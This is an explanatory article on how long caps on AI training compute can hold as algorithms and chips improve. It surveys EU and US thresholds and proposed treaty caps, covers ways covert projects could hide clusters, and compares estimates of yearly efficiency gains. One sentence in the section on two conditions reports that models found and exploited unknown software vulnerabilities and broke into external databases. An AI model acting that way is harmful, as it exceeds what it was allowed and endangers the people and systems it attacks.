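# How long limits on AI computing power can last as algorithms and chips improve

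## How do limits on computing power restrain AI, and why might they expire?

Limits on computing power restrain artificial intelligence by regulating the computation used to build it. Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that works through a huge body of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training the most capable models has taken thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Some governments have therefore passed rules that apply above a certain amount of computation, and researchers have proposed much stricter ones, up to a worldwide ban on large training runs.

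A limit on computing power holds back a dangerous model only while training that model takes more computing power than anyone outside the limit's reach can gather. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed each year, and cheaper chips mean the same money buys more computing power. A limit fixed at one number therefore weakens over time, and it has expired once it no longer prevents the training it was meant to prevent.

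### Measuring a training run

A FLOP, the unit of compute, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed.

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes 6 × parameters × training tokens operations (FLOP), where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 3 × 10^24 for the same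 model.

The total also equals the number of chips times their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. Chips are usually measured in "H100-equivalents"; one H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An inspector who can count chips can therefore calculate an upper limit on what their owner could have trained, without seeing any code.

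Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they treat compute as the available proxy, though regulators would rather restrict the abilities themselves. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought to test for, whereas a developer can calculate in advance how many operations training will take. Compute has also grown as AI has progressed. By their account, the amount used to train top models increased by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

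The other attraction of limiting computing power is that only a few companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced processors, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine chip patterns and are made only by the Dutch firm ASML. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft agreement, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories in the world make all the processor dies for AI chips, though he called the figure speculative.

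### Thresholds, caps and chip controls

Three policy instruments rely on computing power, each in a very different way. The first is a legal threshold that triggers duties when the computing power used to train a model exceeds it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra obligations (European Commission guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land, 2025). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the rules would become enforceable in August 2026 and that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold.

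In the United States, the threshold is 10^26 operations. California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with the same threshold and a yearly independent audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the main step beyond the other states' laws. New York also has a law, which DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes as very similar in scope. These rules could still change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a federal bill that would override such laws for three years, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the federal government was still working on the question.

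These laws require large companies to provide safety frameworks, disclosures and incident reports, but none of them forbids a training run. The requirements don't apply to models below the computing threshold. JD Supra reports a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Even as more models are covered, the number of equally capable models just below the threshold could easily grow too.

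A compute cap forbids training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight later proposals for international agreements and found that four set a numerical limit. Two of the four, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and co-authors and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would also cap computing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s respectively, which is very roughly the speed of 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips.

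| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with DeepSeek-V3 | What happens above it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3 times | Presumption of systemic risk, extra duties | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | 30 times | Transparency and safety duties | In effect since January 2026 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | 30 times | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |
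| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | a third | Ban; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 3 times | Ban | Proposal |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10^27 | 300 times | Ban; licence from 10^25 | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 300 times | Ban; licence from 10^25 | Proposal |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand because people know little about how much computing power it takes to make AI dangerous. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses.

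Chip controls govern who may buy, hold or make the hardware. They include export bans on AI chips and the machines that produce them, ceilings on production, and registers of where each chip is. Because these controls limit the ability to train at all, enforcers don't need to know what anyone is training. A cap on training compute depends on chip controls because outsiders can't directly observe how many FLOP a developer has used. Enforcers therefore have to keep anyone unmonitored from holding enough chips for long enough to reach the cap.

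### A complete regime on paper

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most detailed draft that combines the cap and the controls. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely, which they think may take decades. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run inspections and propose changes to the numerical limits.

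A proposed treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP everywhere. For training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit code, data and a compute estimate beforehand, wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By one count, between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and many of them had parameters that anyone could download. A treaty cannot recall those models, but it can forbid large improvements to them.

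To make the cap enforceable, states would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals, though just one of Nvidia's large rack servers exceeds the limit. To prevent evasion by splitting up clusters, chips in different places would count as one cluster if they work together or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. The figure of 16 is a compromise. Scher's talk a few months earlier had used eight, and the written draft keeps eight as a fallback.

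New chips would be monitored from the factory until they are installed at a declared site. There, inspections, sealed cameras and power measurements would be used to check that the chips are doing permitted work. Operators might also have to rerun samples of their declared jobs. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the chips would be switched off and kept off. Permitted work would mostly be inference, which means running models that have already been trained, so people could keep using the AI services they have.

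The most contested part of the plan is a ban on research. It covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training across scattered sites, and work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they worry that progress would make the limits too hard to enforce. They rely on a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, the clusters that inspectors must find will shrink at the same rate, and inspectors will soon have to look for ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the banned research, few enough to make interviewing them and tracking where they work feasible. In his talk, Scher was less confident and called the verification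 of research bans one of the plan's weak points.

The November 2025 paper takes the view that the agreement would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it then, but says that the political will does not exist.

### Two conditions

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) uses this agreement as the model of a restraint regime and examines what would make it unworkable. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and the models developers can train below the threshold remain harmless.

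In his analysis, a model is dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could substantially help to develop such a model, or if somebody could modify it into either. The definition is this broad because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run, and copies are easy to make and hard to prove deleted. If a regime lets one dangerous model through, it has to start watching inference on small clusters, which is a far larger job. The limit therefore has to stop the precursors too, and those need less compute than the final product.

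Limits on computing power work only if inspectors can find large clusters and dangerous models need more computing power than the law allows. These conditions can fail separately. Distributed training, which links separate sites over ordinary networks for one training run, makes detection harder because no single cluster is big enough to attract an inspector, even though the run still exceeds the legal limit. Smuggled chips have the same effect. Better algorithms weaken both conditions. They bring dangerous models under the legal limit, where a developer could train them openly in an approved facility, and they shrink the cluster that a covert project needs. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed by a factor of between three and sixty each year, a range wide enough to change how long the limits could last.

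The first condition is well supported at present, because most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. The second is a judgement, and such judgements become less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues set their cap slightly below the scale of near-frontier models of August 2025, partly as a buffer against better algorithms, and thought models at the 10^22 scale innocuous. They left inference unrestricted because they thought existing models were not obviously able to speed up the path to superintelligence merely by running. More than a year of progress has followed, and Singer and colleagues write that models have meanwhile found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and broken into external databases. That falls well short of disproving the second condition, but the margin that Scher and colleagues allowed in 2025 is surely smaller today. Barnett doubts that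 anyone would recognise when it is gone.

### Three kinds of expiry

A fixed limit can expire when a dangerous training run comes to require fewer FLOP than the limit allows, because a developer can then carry it out legally. Lowering the limit fixes this, provided that somebody notices the problem and has the authority to act. Higher limits expire sooner, since a cap of 10^27 FLOP allows runs a thousand times larger than a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

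A limit on computing power can also expire when an illegal training run fits in a facility small enough to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten put that threshold at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts. Above it, a data centre needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look odd on a building of its size. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and with 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. The evidence for the exact threshold is thin, because it comes from one open-source classifier of satellite images, which detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, and inspectors can also use sales records and informers. But a determined state could disguise a much bigger site, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of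 a million AI chips, out of 20.2 million, cannot be traced to an owner.

Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for sixteen chips, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform nearly 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, almost eighty times their cap of 10^24. A container with 100 H100s would reach the cap in about four months. Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce the cap, and enforcement has to rely on knowing where the chips went.

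The last way is for the training run to fit on hardware people already own, such as gaming graphics cards or the small clusters the draft agreement leaves alone. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, and Barnett thinks governing AI through compute probably becomes infeasible at that point. There would be no suspicious building to look for and no shipment to stop. Enforcement would mean monitoring private computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and reject as morally undesirable in any case.

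A compute cap can fail because better algorithms bring dangerous training runs under it, or because illegal runs become easy to hide. Which happens first depends on where the cap is set. A run just under 10^27 FLOP, finished in 90 days, takes around 130,000 H100s, and a site of that size is hard to hide. Better algorithms would therefore probably defeat a cap at 10^27 while inspectors could still see every cluster that mattered. With a cap at 10^24, hiding would likely become the problem first. A dangerous run of 10^25 FLOP would still be plainly illegal, but 1,000 H100s in an unremarkable building could complete it in four months. Better algorithms would take longer to undermine a lower cap, but inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters.

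## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Researchers usually describe the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability with a single number. If a capability takes C0 FLOP to train today, then in t years it will take

C(t) = C0 / a^t

where a is the yearly efficiency factor. With a = 3, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10^24 in a year's time and 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. Some studies report the halving time instead, which in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln a. A factor of 3 a year means a halving time of 7.6 months, a factor of 10 means 3.6 months, and a factor of 60 means 2 months.

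The formula assumes that a stays constant and is the same for every capability. Nobody has shown either, and estimates of a differ widely. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 relied on a factor of 3. A month later, Scher put the factor at 20 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis for his institute, MIRI.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

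The disagreement arises partly because people use "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities. One is catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. If one developer reaches a certain level with 10^25 FLOP and another matches it a year later with 10^24, catch-up progress over that year was a factor of ten. Anyone can calculate it from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

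Frontier progress is the yearly improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods and data rather than more compute. It is harder to measure because it depends on how training runs that never happened would have turned out, such as a run with 2012 methods and today's compute. Researchers estimate those results by training small and large models with the same method and extrapolating to untried sizes.

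Catch-up can easily be faster, because followers know that the goal is reachable, often know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the output of the leader's model. But if extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains at the frontier, a better method may be worth more there than anywhere else.

Catch-up progress makes limits on compute expire, because a cap fails once somebody can match the dangerous model with less compute than the cap allows, however far the best models have advanced by then. Frontier progress instead affects how soon a dangerous ability first appears.

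Every measured rate of catch-up is for an ability that some developer had already reached, whereas a treaty against superintelligence is meant to prevent one that nobody has reached. Developers would have no leading model to learn from, so the compute needed would probably fall more slowly than the measured rates suggest.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Most of the older estimates rest on a statistical model of how performance depends on size and date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a known scaling law for language models:

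L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from data. The formula doesn't include a date, so it gives the same loss for a 2014 model and a 2022 model with equal N and D.

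To account for algorithmic progress, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year. A billion parameters in 2022 then count for more than a billion in 2014, and the fit determines how much more. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. The real compute needed for a fixed loss halves in the time effective compute takes to double.

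"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's date, number of parameters, amount of training data and loss on standard collections of text. It compares about 90 versions of a formula relating loss to the other quantities, and selects one that accurately predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. With this formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means it falls by a factor of 2.7 per year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

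The interval differs between versions of the paper. In the version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference, the halving time is still about 8 months, but the 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from 1.5× to 64× a year. The upper end of the yearly rate is ten times higher than in the first version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a rate of roughly 2× to 6× a year from a 2024 study, which matches the first version's narrow interval. Policymakers who rely on that figure will think the rate is more certain than it is.

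The result also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and stops in 2023. Post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length, has since become much more important. Compute and methods also improved together over the period, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 22,000, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that they never observed a reduction even half that large between actual models.

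The economist Parker Whitfill later raised a more damaging objection. The formula treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date, which is false. If the laboratories that spend the most on compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes gains from better methods to compute. Anson Ho, the lead author, accepts that the estimate could be too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. In that case, a factor of 2.7× a year would fall to about 1.1×.

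### Newer data, same approach

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled a different weakness. Models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, so no single benchmark can track progress over many years. They combined 38 of them by giving each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b, and assuming that

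score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and α_b sets its steepness for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On the resulting scale, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute F with the equation C_m = k × log F + b, where k measures how much a model gains from extra compute and b measures the quality of its methods. They found k by comparing models of different sizes in the same family, which share methods and data. They used k to calculate b for every other model and see how fast b rose. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

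Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. The data allowed an estimate of k for only three model families, all made by Meta. The resulting rates were 5× a year for LLaMA, 4× for LLaMA 2 and 20× for LLaMA 3.1. Together, their intervals run from 1× to 50×. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

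They also repeated the calculation for the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable ones, and got about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×. This result is more relevant to a compute cap, since anyone trying to get under one would copy the most efficient methods available. A plain regression of capability on compute and date gave 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×, though regression has difficulty separating the effects of compute and date because the two rose together.

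Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work. The testing organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that

growth of horizon = e × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

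where all the growth rates are logarithmic and e is the response of the horizon to extra compute. From models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they estimated e at about 0.45. With that value, a horizon that doubles every seven months requires compute and efficiency together to grow about fourteenfold a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold, which leaves about 3.5× for better methods.

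The 95% interval runs from 2× to 37×, and most of that width again comes from uncertainty in one number, e. With e at 0.35, the same calculation would give more than 7×. Whitfill and colleagues call the estimate back-of-the-envelope and are cautious about relying on two model families. An advantage of the estimate is that it includes some gains from post-training, and it is still close to the 2024 figure.

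### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The other method needs far less theory. The researcher picks a capability level, finds the first model to reach it, and then lists every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. When the training compute of these models is plotted against date on a logarithmic scale, the points should lie roughly on a falling line, and its slope gives the yearly factor. The researcher repeats this for other levels and averages the results in some way.

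Ho, Denain and colleagues tried this as a check, using ten overlapping bands of capability. The bands gave yearly factors from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. They considered the method unreliable and put the results in an appendix. They warned in particular that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of about 244 million in a year.

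Scher thought they had dismissed the more sensible method. For his own analysis, he took compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI and corrected some that looked wrong. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, at the time an average of ten benchmarks. Using models released between March 2023 and September 2025, he drew a line for every fifth point on the index that had enough models, twelve in all.

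The median of the twelve slopes was 16× a year, and only three levels had a rate below 10×. Scher's weighted mean, which gave more weight to levels he trusted and none to the newest, was 57×. He rounded this to 60×.

The higher of these figures depends heavily on two capability levels. At level 45, the line falls by a factor of 30,000 a year because it begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. Leaving that level out of Scher's table lowers the weighted mean from 57× to about 25×, and also leaving out the next steepest level lowers it to 17×. The median of 16× hardly depends on such extreme levels, so it summarizes his data better.

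The method is also biased because it always picks the model with the lowest compute. An estimate that is too low sets a record, while one that is too high usually goes unnoticed. An early version of Scher's analysis produced a rate of 200× a year because a couple of database entries were wrong. Gaps in the data can also make a trend line start at too much compute. GPT-4 counts as the first model to pass levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models that used less compute had probably passed some of these earlier.

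Scher's overall estimate was therefore lower than his headline figure. He expected catch-up progress of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2× and 200×.

### Two Qwen models

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion, or 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher added 10% for post-training, for a total of 8.6 × 10^24. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Scher estimated its training compute at 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

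The newer model used an eleventh of the compute and scored higher. An elevenfold reduction in seven and a half months is a rate of about 47× a year. The same reduction would take 7.1 months at 57× a year, over ten months at 16×, and more than two years at 3×. Scher chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time, so they illustrate the best methods available rather than typical ones.

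Some of that gain came from using more compute to run the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates that running it cost about $38, versus $3.40 for the older one. But the two models also performed about equally well on a different set of tests before post-training, so longer reasoning can't account for the whole gain.

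### What Scher and Shah disagreed about

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, challenged Scher's analysis soon after it appeared. He argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. Their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a breakthrough in comparison. He thought catching up with Grok was different from catching up with GPT or Claude, and that an average of the two would not describe either one.

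Scher recalculated the results without either model. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, though he noted that removing a couple of data points had still moved the mean a good deal. Scher also pointed out that OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it isn't in the data because nobody outside the company has a good estimate of its training compute. Shah thought that missing models of this kind would make progress look too slow more often than too fast.

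He was more troubled by how widely the estimates varied. Depending on the capability level and the choice of models, the method gave anything from 1.15× a year to numbers with sixteen zeros. Scher agreed that nobody should trust any particular figure, but most of his results were well above the 3× a year he had previously believed.

Shah also objected to the tests. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on known benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Either would make newer models look better than they are. Scher accepted this limitation. The best available check comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues, who compared models' results on benchmarks that leading developers report with their results on ones that they don't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference too small to rule out chance. The frontier was rising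 by 0.55 units a year, so tuning at that level would inflate the measured rates slightly. But the check did not compare older models with newer ones, so it does not directly test Shah's objection.

Shah and Scher disagreed more strongly about inference. Shah pointed out that training compute used to be a fair measure of the compute a capability needs, but that reasoning models shift some of that compute from training to use. Scher replied that reasoning training is an advance in methods like any other. He also argued that running costs matter little for catastrophic risk, citing a study in which AI-written exploits for software flaws cost about $24 per success. Shah answered that tasks this cheap are not yet catastrophic, and that running costs are large enough to matter for the hardest tasks models can do.

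Scher's argument is stronger for a limit on training compute. Such a limit counts the FLOP in the training run, so a method that moves work to inference makes it easier to stay below the limit. Shah's point matters more where a regime also controls the chips people can use after training, because a covert group with a model trained using little compute may lack the hardware to run it at length.

By the end, their views were closer than they had seemed. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. He thought 16× to 26× was a reasonable, perhaps slightly high, estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given benchmark score was falling, but he expected the compute needed for real capability to fall more slowly.

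### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah then each predicted the least compute that anyone would have used, by 29 September 2026, to train a model scoring 65 on the Intelligence Index. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly factor |
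|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13× |

Nobody can settle the forecasts as written, because the index they use has changed. Artificial Analysis rebuilt it in January 2026, and the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The company replaced several of the tests with harder ones in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and changed the index again on 4 September, less than four weeks before the deadline. Raschka (2026) explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that a difference between scores from different versions may reflect the new tests as much as the models.

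Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is a substitute. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists a score of 144 for that model. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists the same score for a model that Alibaba released on 25 February 2026, five months after DeepSeek's. Alibaba's model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, like the Qwen3 model in Scher's comparison.

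Its training compute is not reliably known, but the formula from the Qwen comparison gives rough estimates. A model with 3 billion active parameters takes 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train on about 11 trillion tokens, and 3 × 10^23 to train on 17 trillion. Alibaba probably used more than 17 trillion. If the run was about as large as the one for Qwen3-30B-A3B, it took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what DeepSeek used. That is more than either central forecast but within both 80% intervals, and the forecasters had allowed another seven months.

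A rate of 3× a year fits this case badly. It would put the requirement at about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP after a full year, and a model of this size would have to train on about 70 trillion tokens to use that much compute. But the match is imperfect, since the Qwen model did worse than DeepSeek's on three of the four tests Epoch AI lists for both, and equally well on the fourth. In a simulated business, for example, the Qwen model ended with $463 and DeepSeek's with $1,034.

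Later models show the same trend. Copies of Artificial Analysis scores from spring 2026 put DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 32.9 on the rebuilt index (Design for Online's *DeepSeek*) and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters, at about 43 (Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026)). In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that a model with 27 billion parameters had come within a point of one with 1.7 trillion. But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If all 27 billion parameters are active, training on 23 trillion tokens would take as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did.

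The compute needed to match DeepSeek's model probably fell by at least a factor of five within the year. It is unknown whether the drop was thirteenfold or twentyfold, because few developers now publish how much compute they use for training.

### How wide is the disagreement?

Ho gave a later estimate in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter from February 2026. His best guess, counting post-training, was that the compute needed falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. As of November, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, included no newer estimate.

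| Estimate | Main evidence | Yearly factor | Range given | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3×; later 1.5× to 64× | 8.4 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Length of software tasks | 3.5× | 2× to 37× | 6.6 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), main method | 38 combined benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.6 months |
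| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), cheapest models | The same benchmarks | 10× | 2× to 400× | 3.6 months |
| Scher (2025), median | Cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across levels | 3 months |
| Scher (2025), overall judgement | The above and earlier studies | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.8 months |
| Ho (2026), overall judgement | Review of all these | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.6 months |

Ho said that the evidence is weak and that his answer might change from one day to the next. He kept to "several times a year" because different methods all produce that figure and direct comparisons support it. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a well-known test of general knowledge, which works out to a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Ho also gave a reason to doubt his figure. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be a million times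 more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That seems too much for two fairly similar designs. Ho thinks that better data explains a large part of the gain, and that progress may have sped up recently.

Several other estimates are close to 3× a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, a figure quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Gundlach and colleagues estimated in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that better algorithms account for about 3× a year of the fall in the price of running models. Scher counted such price trends as mild evidence against his higher numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) compared the price-based figure with halving times of 8.4 months for language models and 9 months for image recognition, and treated their agreement as support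 for a common baseline.

That agreement offers only limited reassurance about a compute cap. The language and image figures come from older models and leave out post-training, and the price figure measures the cost of running a model, not of training one. None of them tracks the least compute needed to train a model that matches a recent leader. For that quantity, the evidence since 2023 favours a rate nearer 10× than 3×.

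The newer estimates also share much of their material. Nearly all of them use Epoch AI's figures for training compute, Ho worked on two of the studies, and both *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and Whitfill and colleagues depend on the Llama 3.1 family to estimate the value of extra compute. An error in this shared material would push several results in the same direction, so agreement among the four studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

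Scher's range of 2× to 200× is a judgement about a single year, not a measurement. The range is narrower when expressed as halving times, which run from 12 months to 1.6 months, a ratio of about eight. The top of the range relies heavily on steep trend lines fitted to a few models, and no study has shown a rate of 200× lasting for several years. Most estimates near the bottom leave out post-training or depend on doubtful assumptions about how laboratories differ. The range of 3× to 60× that Barnett cites covers most of the central estimates.

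Even the lowest plausible rates are fast for a law or treaty. At 2× a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by three-quarters in two years. If officials plan for 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, a dangerous training run will need about one-eleventh of the compute they expect after two years. None of the studies measured an ability that could cause a catastrophe, and the compute needed to reach a given score on a general benchmark may fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed for the dangerous skills a limit is meant to prevent.

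## Where do the savings come from, and do small training runs get them?

Savings that appear only in very large training runs do little for a project with few chips. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP by 90%, but for a run of 10^22 FLOP by only 10%. The laboratories with the biggest data centres would advance quickly, while a covert project with sixteen H100s would gain little. If most savings followed this pattern, a fixed limit would last much longer than the yearly rates of improvement measured at the frontier suggest. But if the savings come mainly from better training data, or from copying what a stronger model has learned, small projects can get most of them.

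### Savings that grow with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred for the decade up to 2023. They trained small models, removed modern features one at a time, and measured how much more compute the older version needed to predict text equally well.

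Most features made little difference. In a model with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) gave a gain of 1.17×, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. The gains also overlapped. Undoing four features together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.43 if their separate effects multiplied, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Everything Gundlach and colleagues tested came to less than 10×, and they estimated from published studies that other inventions added less than another 10×. That left a factor of more than 200 to explain.

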